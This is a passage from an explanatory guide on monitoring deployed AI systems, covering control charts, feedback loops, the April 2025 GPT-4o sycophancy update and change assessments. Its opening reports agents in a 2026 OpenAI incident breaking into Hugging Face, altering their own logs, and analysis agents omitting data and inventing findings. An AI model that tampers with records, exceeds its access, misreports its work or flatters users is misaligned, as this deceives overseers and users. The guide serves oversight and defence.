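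OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR asked how OpenAI had put the set together, OpenAI provided nearly 1,200 from a broader search. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct those times and could check its method against only 20 exact ones.

The agents had also interfered with the record. In over 7 per cent of the transcripts, some entries showed a different command from the one the agent had run. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Before OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, agents had held administrator rights on the machines that stored them. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had changed the messages in any important way but could not rule it out. Any organisation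 that runs agents should therefore store their logs where the agents cannot write to them.

The transcripts were so long that the researchers delegated much of the reading to other AI agents, which used about $400,000 of computing credit. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, and METR was not confident that it would have caught them lying. A board that has an AI system summarise its logs faces the same kinds of risk and should have people check a sample of the summaries against the originals.

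METR could not run the main model involved in the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI had deactivated it. For future incidents, METR wants investigators to be able to rerun every model, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### The control chart

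Suppose the agency's records are complete, and the share of unfounded investigations has risen from 60 per cent at launch to 64 per cent this month. That is 320 out of 500 instead of 300. The board has to decide whether to ask for an explanation.

A control chart is a time chart with limits that show how far an indicator varies by chance. Walter Shewhart and W. Edwards Deming promoted the method for factories in the 1930s. To draw one, the agency marks a centre line at 60 per cent and calculates the standard deviation, which measures how far the monthly share typically varies from the centre by chance. For a share *p* of *n* cases, this is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.6 × 0.4/500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The usual limits lie three standard deviations on either side of the centre, at 53.4 and 66.6 per cent. If the true share stays at 60 per cent, the monthly share will fall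 outside these limits about once in 370 months.

A month at 64 per cent is well inside the limits. Chance alone would produce a figure at least that high about one month in 27, so if the board demanded an explanation, the agency might have to invent one.

The limits depend on the number of cases, so each group needs its own:

| | Investigations | Standard deviation (points) | Lower limit | Upper limit |
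|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups, one month | 500 | 2.2 | 53.4% | 66.6% |
| Online (A), one month | 400 | 2.4 | 52.7% | 67.3% |
| Paper (B), one month | 100 | 4.9 | 45.3% | 74.7% |
| Paper (B), three months together | 300 | 2.8 | 51.5% | 68.5% |

In the earlier example, the unfounded share rose to 80 per cent among paper claims and fell to 55 per cent among online ones. On a chart combining both groups, that month's figure would be exactly on the centre line. On separate charts, the online figure would be within its limits, but the paper figure would be far above its upper limit.

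A slow deterioration can stay inside the limits for a long time. Suppose the monthly figures for both groups together are 61, 63, 62, 64, 61, 62, 65 and 63 per cent. None is outside the limits, but all eight are above the centre line. If each month were equally likely to fall above or below the line, the chance of all eight falling above it would be one in 256, so the board should treat such a run as a signal. Over the eight months, the agency carried out 105 more unfounded investigations than it would have at 60 per cent.

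This rule works only if the centre line is in the right place. If the true share at launch was 62 per cent but the agency measured 60 per cent in a good month, eight months in a row above 60 per cent would have a nearly one-in-five chance of occurring without any change. The agency should use the launch figure as a provisional centre and replace it with the average of the first year's 6,000 investigations if the chart shows no signals that year. After that it should keep the line fixed, because a centre that moves every year would follow a slow deterioration and hide it.

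### False alarms

A dashboard with many indicators will produce false alarms even with wide limits. Forty monthly indicators give 480 figures a year. With limits set at three standard deviations, about 0.27 per cent of these figures, or 1.3 a year, will fall outside by chance. If the agency flagged every result with less than a 5 per cent probability of arising by chance, as many statistical reports do, it could expect 24 false alarms a year. The board would have about six false alarms to discuss at each quarterly meeting, along with any real problems.

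Extra rules catch more real changes but also add false alarms. Cordier, Le Thien and colleagues (2024) used two rules in *A time-adjusted control chart for monitoring surgical outcome variations*. They counted a signal when one figure was more than three standard deviations from the centre line, or when two out of three successive figures were between two and three standard deviations from it on the same side. Together, the rules gave a false alarm for one figure in 225, or an 8.5 per cent chance of at least one false alarm over 20 quarters. On the agency's forty indicators, they would produce about two false alarms a year. A further rule that flagged eight months in a row on the same side of the line would add nearly two more.

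These calculations assume the cases are independent, which they often are not. If one strict investigator handles most of the paper claims and then goes on leave, the results will vary more than the formula predicts. Similarly, patients in the same hospital tend to have similar results, so Cordier and colleagues widened their limits.

Seasonal variation can also be mistaken for a change in performance. Cordier and colleagues examined 151,588 stays for bowel surgery in 148 French hospitals. Between July and September, 4.2 per cent of patients died in hospital, against 3.9 per cent over the whole year. The summer patients were older and more often emergencies. The researchers compared ordinary charts with charts that also adjusted for the year and season, and 19 of the 59 signals appeared on only one of the two. They treated the adjusted charts as correct, so the study does not prove that the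 adjustment finds more real problems. Adjusting for a general trend can also hide a fault that everyone shares. If the software firm sent a bad update to all thirteen agencies using its model, a chart that compared each agency with the average would show nothing unusual.

### Late outcomes and small groups

The share of unfounded investigations can change until every investigation is finished, so a board that reads it early might see an improvement that isn't real. Suppose investigators have closed 300 of March's 500 cases by the end of April, and 150 of those were unfounded. The share is 50 per cent, below the lower limit of 51.5 per cent for 300 cases. But cases with obvious errors may have been quicker to close. If 150 of the remaining 200 turn out to be unfounded, the final figure for March is 60 per cent.

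The agency can avoid this by comparing cases of the same age. It could calculate the share among cases closed within 60 days of selection and compare it with the same figure from launch. While it waits for cases to close, it can chart what it already knows, such as how many claims the model selects from each group and how often investigators overrule the model. A sudden doubling in selected paper claims would be worth investigating even before anyone knew how many of them were in order.

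The chart also takes longer to detect an increase in a small group, so it protects that group much less well. If the true unfounded share rose to 70 per cent among online claims, a single month's figure would have about an 87 per cent chance of falling outside the limits. The same rise among paper claims, the smaller group, would have only a 16 per cent chance of doing so, and the board could expect to wait about six months for a signal.

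Combining three months of paper claims raises the chance of detecting the increase to about 71 per cent, compared with a 41 per cent chance of at least one signal when the three months are charted separately. But a sudden, severe fault might go unnoticed until the end of the quarter, so the agency should keep both charts. For groups much smaller than this, statistics are of little use and somebody should read the individual cases. Cordier and colleagues left out hospitals with fewer than 100 operations a year, which is reasonable in a study, but a regulator that did the same would be unfair to those hospitals' patients.

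### What hospital boards do with charts

Hospital boards have interpreted figures like these for much longer than AI ethics boards have, but they often do so without any indication of chance variation. In an earlier sample of 30 English hospitals, 14 had no control charts in their board papers.

In *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions* (2022), Kudrna, Bird and colleagues studied an attempt by the National Health Service to change this. Trainers used each hospital's own data to teach board members for about 90 minutes and analysts and other staff for a day. The researchers compared ten hospitals that took the training with ten similar ones that did not. For each hospital, they examined one set of board papers from before the training and one from at least six months after, a total of 40 sets containing 6,287 charts.

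In the trained hospitals, the share of charts that were control charts rose from 7 per cent (89 of 1,235) to 21 per cent (328 of 1,567). In the other hospitals, it rose from 0.6 per cent (9 of 1,585) to 1.2 per cent (23 of 1,900). After adjusting for these starting levels, the researchers estimated that trained hospitals used control charts nine times as much as the others (95 per cent confidence interval: three to 32 times).

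That is a large effect for a day's training, but the results varied widely. At one hospital, the share of control charts rose from zero to 72 per cent, while two hospitals still had none. At another, the share rose from 45 to 70 per cent even though the number of control charts fell from 52 to 47, because the board received fewer charts overall. The hospitals were not assigned to training at random, and those that took it already used more control charts, so they may have been keener to improve.

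The charts were often hard to interpret. Of the study's 449 control charts, 107 had unlabelled limits and another 191 had limits labelled only "UCL" or "LCL", for the upper and lower limits, without saying how many standard deviations they represented. The study's main limitation is that it counted charts in board papers and did not measure whether boards made better decisions. Kudrna and colleagues cite a randomised French trial in which surgical departments that used control charts had better patient outcomes. But those departments also had three days of training, structured meetings and logbooks, and their surgical teams were reviewing their own results, whereas an ethics board has much less direct control over what it monitors.

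Brown (2019), in *Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality*, studied what the boards of eight Australian public hospitals do with their figures. She read a year of board papers at each hospital, observed a meeting of each board's quality committee and interviewed 39 people. Five of the boards received summary tables with traffic-light colours. A quality manager complained that chance variation could turn an indicator red and make the board think "oh my god we're not doing well in this" when the hospital was fine.

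Unrealistic targets caused red flags too. If a hospital aims for no patient falls, the indicator will be red almost every month, and Brown warns that board members can get used to it. One hospital responded by counting only preventable falls. That makes the target more realistic, but it gives whoever decides what was preventable considerable power over the result. Arrows showing whether a figure had gone up or down since the last report did not help boards tell real change from chance variation, because almost any figure will have moved one way or the other.

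Some hospitals added written comments that interpreted each figure and stated what staff were doing about it, with "no action required" as an option. Eight case studies cannot establish that such comments improve care, but the practice seems well worth copying, because without that option staff may feel obliged to announce a new initiative whenever a figure changes.

### Who must act, and by when

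The agency's 70 per cent threshold is the most the board will tolerate, while the control limits show how far chance moves the figure. Among online claims, a month at 68 per cent would be outside the limits but below the threshold, so the agency should look for a cause even though the board has not yet said that level is unacceptable. Among paper claims, chance alone would push the figure above 70 per cent about once every five and a half years. The board can accept that because the immediate consequence is only a message and ten case files. Before suspending the model permanently, it would want stronger evidence, such as a figure above 74.7 per cent or serious faults in the files.

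The agency and the board could agree on these steps before launch:

| What happens | Who acts | What they do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month falls outside the limits, with neither group above 70% | Head of claims analysis | Checks the data, recent model changes and unfinished cases; records the likely cause | 5 working days |
| Eight months in a row above 60% | Head of claims analysis | Does the same and reports to the board | 10 working days |
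| Either group above 70% | The agency | Tells the board and sends ten case files from that group | 5 working days |
| The board receives such a report | The board's chair | Calls a meeting to continue, restrict or suspend selection | 10 working days after the report |
| Logs are missing for more than 1% of claims | Head of claims analysis | Tells the board which claims and why | 5 working days |

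Missing logs are on the list because otherwise the easiest way to avoid crossing a threshold would be to stop recording. The chair needs a deadline because the board normally meets only every three months. There should also be a default if the board can't meet in time, and the safest is for the model to stop selecting claims from the affected group. If 80 per cent of investigations are unfounded, not selecting paper claims for a month would spare 80 people a pointless investigation and leave 20 real errors undiscovered.

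OpenAI had plenty of records in July 2026 but was slow to act on them. The main activity began on 8 July, and an internal monitoring tool first raised an alert on 19 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The next day, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. By then Hugging Face had disclosed the incident. METR found that the agents had sent more than a thousand messages within a few hours of the first. The one-message threshold suggested earlier for isolated agents could have alerted OpenAI that evening, if the alert had reached someone with the authority to stop the test.

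Once somebody has acted, the board needs to know whether the action worked. The processes that Brown says a hospital board needs include tracking whether actions are completed and what effect they have. At the agency, each crossed threshold could stay on the dashboard, with the name of the person responsible and the date of the decision, until the figure had been back within its limits for three months. If the board decided to do nothing, its reasons would stay there too.

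## Showing how feedback changes a system

A control chart can show the benefits agency's board that an indicator has changed, but the model itself may have caused the change. Feedback occurs when a system's own effects, or people's reactions to it, influence its later data, objective or behaviour. Ordinary indicators often hide this feedback because the system has helped to produce the figures.

### Three routes

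Feedback can change the data developers use to train the next version of a model. The model selects most of the claims the agency checks, so if the software firm retrains it on the results, the new version will learn mainly about the kinds of claims the old one selected. Banks have the same problem, as Fybish and Susnjak (2025) point out in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works. A bank that follows a model's lending recommendations will later have repayment records only for people whose loans it approved.

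Feedback can also change the system's objective, which is what developers train it to achieve. Suppose investigators could rate each claim the model selects, and the firm trained the next version to earn high ratings. Investigators might prefer cases they can close quickly, so the model could start to select more claims with simple slips and fewer with serious errors.

Finally, people change what they do. A news site that recommends whatever gets the most clicks may lead editors to write clickbait headlines, an example from the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022). An investigation can cause the error it is looking for, which makes the prediction behind it self-fulfilling. For example, a claimant who goes 81 days without payments, as in the trace described earlier, may move in with relatives and forget to report the new address.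 A self-negating prediction prevents its own outcome, as when a hospital predicts that a patient will be readmitted and arranges follow-up care that keeps the patient well.

The remedies differ. Random checks can improve the data, and a provider can withdraw a bad objective, but neither step will stop claimants from responding to the model.

### How a model can create its own data

Machine learning usually assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, dropped that assumption. They write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Deploying the model produces a distribution of data, D(θ), which is the mix of cases and outcomes that people observe while the model is in use. The developer then fits the next model to that data:

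θₜ₊₁ = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from D(θₜ)

Here *z* is a case with its outcome, ℓ is the loss (a penalty for predicting badly) and E is the average. The next model is the one with the lowest average loss on data that the current model helped to create.

A model is at a stable point, θₛ, if retraining returns the same model:

θₛ = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from D(θₛ)

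For example, suppose 70 per cent of a risky group of borrowers default when a bank charges everyone the same interest rate. A model fitted to these records predicts 70 per cent, so the bank charges the group more, and 74 per cent default. The retrained model predicts 74 per cent, the bank raises the group's interest rate again, and 74.8 per cent default. With further retraining, the default rate settles at 75 per cent, where the model's prediction is exactly right, but using the model has raised defaults by five percentage points. A safer group, which gets cheaper loans, moves from 30 to 25 per cent. These numbers come from putting values into a coin-tossing example by Perdomo and colleagues.

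A stable model need not have the lowest possible loss. In the same example, the model with the lowest loss on the data that results from its own predictions gives the risky group an 83 per cent chance of default, and about 77 per cent of them then default. Its prediction is too high, but it pushes borrowers further from an even chance of default, which makes their outcomes easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues call this model "performatively optimal". Its lower loss comes partly from more defaults in the risky group, so a board should ask to see the default rate as well as the model's accuracy.

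Repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the model's influence on the data is weak enough. The condition is that ρ = *L*β/γ is less than 1. *L* measures how far the data shift when the model changes, β how strongly a shift in the data affects training, and γ how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from the best fit. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, survey the research that has followed from this result. When the condition holds, each retraining reduces the distance to the stable point to at most ρ times what it was:

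‖θₜ₊₁ − θₛ‖ ≤ ρ‖θₜ − θₛ‖

In the loan example, each retraining cuts the gap between the prediction and the stable value to a fifth of its size, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 1 point, then to 0.2.

The agency's model fails this condition because it uses a cut-off. The agency lets through a claim that scores 0.80 but investigates one that scores 0.81, so a tiny change in the model can cause a large change in the data. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, note that such cut-offs are common in medicine and education, and that there may then be no single stable model. They prove that a developer can still reach a stable mixture, in which the system picks at random from several models for each prediction. For a model with *d* parameters and a tolerance of ε, their method needs roughly *d* × log(1/ε) deployments, and no method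 can do much better in the worst case when the tolerance is small.

That is far fewer deployments than earlier methods need, but it may still be too many for a public body. With 20 parameters and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives about 92 deployments, ignoring constants. An agency that updates its model every quarter would need about 23 years. Two people with identical claims might also get different treatment because the system happened to pick different models, and an ethics board may not accept that.

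Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about strong feedback. Hardt assumes that outcomes depend partly on something the model cannot influence, such as the quality of a video, which he calls a stable signal. In the simplest version, retraining follows this rule:

next prediction = (*a* × stable signal + *b* × current prediction) / (1 + δ)

The number *b* is the strength of the feedback, and δ is a penalty the developer adds to keep predictions small. Retraining converges if the size of *b* is less than 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty can control even very strong feedback. If clicks depend 90 per cent on a site's own ranking and 10 per cent on quality, the ranking will eventually reflect quality. But each retraining leaves 90 per cent of the error, so removing nine-tenths of the original error takes 22 rounds, or five and a half years if the site retrains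 quarterly.

With a penalty, the system may rank cases correctly but score all of them wrongly. That is fine for a list of videos, where only the order matters, but more of a problem for an agency that uses a fixed cut-off. Hardt's result also holds only if every kind of case keeps appearing in the data, and some ways of allocating investigations remove whole groups from it.

### North and South

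Suppose the agency serves two regions, North and South, each with 5,000 claims a month. Of its 500 investigations, 300 are in North and 200 in South. Investigators find a real error in 40 per cent of cases in each region, which is 120 errors in North and 80 in South. They find more errors in North because they check more claims there, but a manager who sees only the counts will conclude that North has the bigger problem.

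What happens next depends on how the agency uses these results:

| Rule for next month's 500 investigations | North | South | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to errors found | 300 | 200 | The same split every month, for ever |
| All to the region with more errors found | 500 | 0 | South produces no more data |
| In proportion to errors per investigation | 250 | 250 | An equal split, since both rates are 40 per cent |

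The first rule never corrects the original imbalance, even though it looks moderate. It also turns a small real difference in error rates into a large difference in the number of investigations. If 44 per cent of South's investigations found an error and North's rate stayed at 40 per cent, North's investigations would fall from 300 to 162 after a year and to 23 after three years.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proved that feedback can skew where police patrol. It modelled a police force as an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each area. The force draws a ball to decide where to send an officer, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime. When both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends only on the starting balls and chance, so the force never learns that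 the areas are equal. When the rates are 10 and 11 per cent, the force ends up sending every patrol to the area with the higher rate.

The researchers also ran a simulation based on drug crime in Oakland, California. Based on estimated drug use, the busier of two districts should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols, but the urn model eventually sent all of them there. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not eliminate it. When the researchers simulated PredPol, a commercial system, its allocations varied widely from run to run and did not settle on the right share.

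Ensign and colleagues' remedy was to give a crime less weight the more often police visit the area where they found it. In the simulations, this brought both the urn model and PredPol close to the right split. The agency can do much the same by dividing the errors found in each region by the number of investigations there, which gives 120/300 and 80/200, or 40 per cent each. But this works only if investigators are equally good at finding errors in both regions. Ensign and colleagues make a similar assumption about police, and warn that their solution might fail without it. The agency also can't calculate a rate for South once it has no investigations there.

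The rate per investigation also covers only claims that the model selected. The agency can estimate errors in the rest from its monthly check of 200 randomly chosen unselected claims, 100 from each region. Suppose that in a year these checks find 19 errors in 1,200 claims from North and 29 in 1,200 from South. Applying those rates to all unselected claims gives about 75 missed errors a month in North and 115 in South. Adding the errors that investigators found, 120 in North and 80 in South, gives a total of about 195 in each region, with a margin of roughly 40 either way. The regions have about the same number of errors, but the agency is finding more of them in North.

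Random checks burden many people who have done nothing wrong, about 196 of the 200 claimants each month. The agency should therefore check these claims on paper, without stopping anyone's payments, and fully investigate only those where it finds a problem.

### Warnings that look wrong because they worked

In medicine, feedback can make a model look less accurate than it is. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns doctors when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. If doctors respond with fluids and a steroid and the patient's blood pressure stays up, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records.

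Suppose the model warns that 100 patients will deteriorate, and 60 of them would do so without treatment. Treatment prevents this in 50 of them, so only ten deteriorate. An analyst who compares warnings with outcomes will conclude that 10 per cent of the warnings were correct, when the true figure is 60 per cent, and more effective treatment would make the model look even less accurate.

In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) measured how large this effect could get by simulating extra treatment for patients flagged by a published hospital model. They tracked the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the bad outcome than to one who does not (0.5 is no better than chance). As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the model had not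 changed. A hospital that saw this drop on a dashboard might well switch off a model that was saving lives.

They propose correcting the figures by estimating how many bad outcomes the model's use has prevented. For the share of warnings that are right, the correction is:

true share = observed share + (outcomes prevented, as a share of all patients) / (warnings, as a share of all patients)

In the example, this gives 0.10 + 0.05/0.10 = 0.60. The 0.05 is hard to estimate because doctors may treat the sickest patients first for reasons not in the records. This would distort the estimate, and no test can rule it out. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient or hospital stay. A hospital could avoid the estimate by withholding warnings for a random group of patients, but Ansari and colleagues point out that withholding them becomes hard to justify once doctors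 rely on the model.

Good accuracy can be just as misleading. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that gives certain transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9 per cent chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10 per cent chance, so these patients don't get it and die. When developers retrain the model on the new records, it predicts that such patients have no chance of survival.

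van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when this can happen. In a simple setting with two groups of patients, suppose doctors used to treat everyone and now treat only the group with the better prognosis. If the model becomes better at telling the groups apart after deployment, its use has done harm. The treated group's outcomes haven't changed, so the gap can have widened only because the untreated group is doing worse. They also show that a model whose predicted risks match outcomes both before and after deployment is useless for deciding treatment, because it has changed nothing.

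An accuracy chart therefore needs two others beside it, one showing how often staff act on the model's output and one showing what happens to the people concerned. The board must also decide what the accuracy figure should measure. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) argues that it must be a causal quantity, which accounts for the model's own effects, and that this choice determines what data a hospital must collect.

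Retraining can make matters worse, because the new model learns from outcomes that the old one has already altered. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a simulation of models for intensive care. After one retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost between 9 and 39 per cent of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged. A mortality model created after a kidney injury model was already in use lost 8 to 15 per cent. A hospital that monitors each model separately could easily miss this interaction.

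The problem also affects real systems, such as Scotland's SPARRA score, which predicts emergency hospital admissions. When researchers developed version 4, general practitioners could already see version 3 scores and might have acted on them. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* lists this among the practical difficulties of deploying the new version.

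The benefits agency could run into this problem by trying to help claimants. Suppose it starts writing to people whose claims the model has selected, asking them to check their details before an investigator calls. Of the 500 selected claims, 200 contain real errors, and 80 of those are corrected after the letters. Investigators then find errors in only 120 claims, so the unfounded share rises from 60 to 76 per cent, above the board's threshold of 70. The model has not got worse, and the letters have spared 80 people an accusation, but the board will see this only if the agency logs the letters and the corrections.

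### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how user feedback had changed the model's training objective.

During training, the model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and the training process makes highly rated responses more likely. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

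Before launch, the model did well in offline evaluations, which are tests on prepared questions, and the small number of users who got it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before deployment. It had to decide whether the testers' impressions justified holding back a model with good results. It launched the model, and later called this "the wrong call".

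OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

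The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because, like the new reward signal, it essentially measured whether users liked the answers. If people enjoy flattery, a more flattering model will do well on both. An indicator that has become part of the objective is no longer an independent check on it.

A panel showing changes to the training objective could have revealed the problem. It would have listed the new reward signal and its weight, and below that charted the share of responses that got a thumbs-up for the old and new versions. It would also have charted how often each version agreed with the user in a fixed set of test conversations where the user is plainly mistaken or planning something reckless. If both figures had risen after the change, sycophancy would have been an obvious explanation. The testers' comments belong on the same panel.

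Someone would have had to write those test conversations in advance, which was feasible because OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. But the panel would not have stopped the launch by itself, because managers already knew about the testers' unease and launched anyway. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. An outside overseer would have had even less information, because OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and didn't announce it proactively, and it gave too little detail in the release notes about what had changed.

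### Reward Reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a "living document" that developers update throughout a system's life to record changes in its objective. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise a reward, but the format is also meant for ordinary models that developers retrain.

Model cards, which are more familiar, describe a model's intended uses and performance. In a paper revised in 2023, Gilbert and colleagues argue that issuing a new card for each version would not be enough. A card does not explain why the designers chose a particular learning method, what they expected from it, or what evidence would show they were wrong. It also describes the model as fixed, when its effects may depend on how people have adapted to it.

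A Reward Report has six sections. They cover the system's context, what it is optimising and why, how it may affect different groups, its technical design, its evaluation, and plans for maintaining it. A change log follows, and this is the most useful part for an oversight body. An entry at the benefits agency might read:

> In version 2.2, dated 1 June, the provider added investigators' ratings to the objective, with a weight of 20 per cent. It expects the unfounded share to fall from 60 to 55 per cent. It will remove the ratings if the average overpayment found per error falls by more than a tenth. The head of claims analysis approved the change.

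The third sentence matters most because it commits the provider to a test before anyone knows the result. If the unfounded share falls to 55 per cent but investigators are now finding only trivial errors, the provider can't simply declare the change a success.

There is little sign that anyone has adopted Reward Reports. The researchers wrote the published examples themselves, including those for Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, the game-playing system MuZero and the film recommender MovieLens. The Reward Reports website offers a template and invites contributions, but it lists no company or regulator that uses the reports. OpenAI has promised to explain the known limitations of each ChatGPT update, which is a small part of what a Reward Report covers. In medicine, Balcarcel and colleagues note that TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, does not require developers to report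 how treatment prompted by a model might affect the model's later performance.

Researchers could use such records too. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has collected real data by deploying a series of models and recording how each one changed the data. Researchers have mostly relied on simulations, partly because real experiments of this kind are expensive and may be unethical. An agency that kept a good change log would be collecting some of this evidence anyway.

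### Four panels

The benefits agency could put the main evidence about feedback on four panels:

| Panel | What it shows | Example | When the board should ask for an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version timeline | Every update, retraining and change of cut-off, marked on the same time axis as the indicators | Version 2.2 on 1 June; cut-off lowered from 0.81 to 0.79 on 10 June | An indicator moves soon after a change, or successive versions differ more and more |
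| Changes of objective | What the provider trains the model to achieve, with weights, reasons and the result that would reverse the change | Investigators' ratings added at 20 per cent | There is no test independent of the new objective |
| Share of training data shaped by the system | Training records by source and region | 6,000 of 8,400 records come from claims the model selected, or 71 per cent | The share passes 80 per cent, or either region has fewer than 1,000 random records |
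| Random-sample results | Errors in randomly chosen claims, beside errors in selected ones | 19 in 1,200 for North, 29 in 1,200 for South | A region gets far more investigations than its estimated errors justify |

The version timeline works best if the agency doesn't change several things at once. In the example, nobody could tell whether the new objective or the lower cut-off had caused a change in late June. The agency also has to allow time for people to react. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that traffic may settle within hours of a new route recommendation, while loan applicants may take years to learn how to respond to a new model.

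The timeline can also show whether retraining is settling down. The agency keeps a fixed set of old claims, perhaps 1,000, and has every new version score them. In the loan example, the prediction rose by 4 points and then by 0.8. The second change is a fifth of the first, so the feedback is weak and the model is close to a stable point. If each change were larger than the one before, the feedback would be pushing the model further from a stable point. Hardt shows that two successive changes are enough to calculate the strength of the feedback in his basic model, but only if nothing else has changed. A new benefit rule could produce the same pattern, so the board should treat this figure as a reason to ask questions.

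For the training-data panel, the agency has to decide which records count as shaped by the system. A sensible definition is any record that exists because of the model's output, or whose outcome might have been different without it. In a year, the model selects 6,000 claims for investigation, and random checks add 2,400 more. The provider can't pool the two groups without weighting them, because each randomly checked claim represents about 47 unselected claims, while each selected claim represents only itself. Without the weights, the new model will greatly overestimate how common errors are.

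How quickly real text corrects a model's errors depends on what the developer does with old data, as Hardt's analysis of language models illustrates. Suppose a tenth of each new batch of training data is real text and the previous model wrote the rest. If each batch replaces the old data, the starting model's influence shrinks by 10 per cent a round and has practically vanished after 100 rounds. If the developer instead keeps all the old data, and the first data set is the same size as each later batch, nearly two-thirds of the original error remains after 100 rounds. The panel should therefore show the make-up of the whole training set as well as the latest batch.

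Comparing the random sample with the selected claims helps to identify the cause of a change. If the share of unfounded claims rises among selected claims but stays the same in the random sample, the cause is probably the model or the way staff use it. If the share changes in both, the claims themselves may have changed, perhaps because of a new benefit rule. But claimants who adapt their answers to the model do so whether or not it selects them, so this feedback affects the random sample too. To detect it, the agency would need to compare its claimants with similar people whose claims no model has scored.

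## Comparing ethical assessments before and after a change

On 1 June the software firm replaces version 2.1 of the benefits agency's model with version 2.2. The ethics board approved the old version, so it has to decide whether its reasons still hold. To find out, it can carry out a before-and-after assessment, which means doing the same ethical assessment on the system before and after a defined change. There are five steps:

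1. Decide in advance which changes require a new assessment.
2. Freeze the baseline. The agency keeps the old version in working order, with its settings, its results for each group, the completed assessment and the evidence behind each answer.
3. Repeat the assessment with the same questions, definitions and scales.
4. Compare the results and estimate how much of any difference the change caused.
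5. Record the decision, the reasons for it and any dissent.

The second step is easy to neglect, because nobody needs the old version once the new one works. But an agency that deletes version 2.1 cannot rerun it. METR had this problem with the model OpenAI had deactivated.

### Which changes count

The EU's AI Act has its own trigger for providers of high-risk systems, the "substantial modification". *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines this as a change to a system already on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan for in its first conformity assessment, the process of showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter its intended purpose.

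Under the AI Act, a change that the provider already covered in its first assessment does not count as a substantial modification, which rewards providers for planning broadly at the start. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, calls the scope of that assessment a strategic choice. He gives the example of an invented retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants. Using the system to choose staff for promotion, with new data and a feature that analyses videos, would probably be a substantial modification. The answer is less clear for routine retraining on the last twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift performance between demographic groups. It is also unclear for lowering the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page, which changes no code or training data.

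A change to one system can also cause harm in another. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one model to estimate patients' risk before surgery and a second to raise the alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. The alarm is more sensitive for patients with a high risk score. The first model's provider recalibrates it, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The unchanged alarm may now work worse because its developers tested it with the old scores.

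An ethics board can set wider triggers than the law does. The agency's board might use these:

| Change | What the agency repeats |
|---|---|
| New purpose, new kind of claimant, new training objective or different underlying model | The whole assessment |
| Retraining on similar data, a new cut-off or a new data source | The measured results for each group, and everything else if any group does worse |
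| New benefit rules, or another system starts using the scores | The questions that the change affects |
| A repair that leaves every score on the 1,000 old test claims unchanged | Nothing, but the agency logs the repair |

Version 2.2 adds investigators' ratings to the training objective, so it needs the whole assessment. The board should also repeat the assessment every year and compare the results with those from launch and from the previous version. Otherwise, six small updates could each raise the share of paper claims that are unfounded by 1.5 points, taking it from 60 to 69 per cent, without any single increase looking serious.

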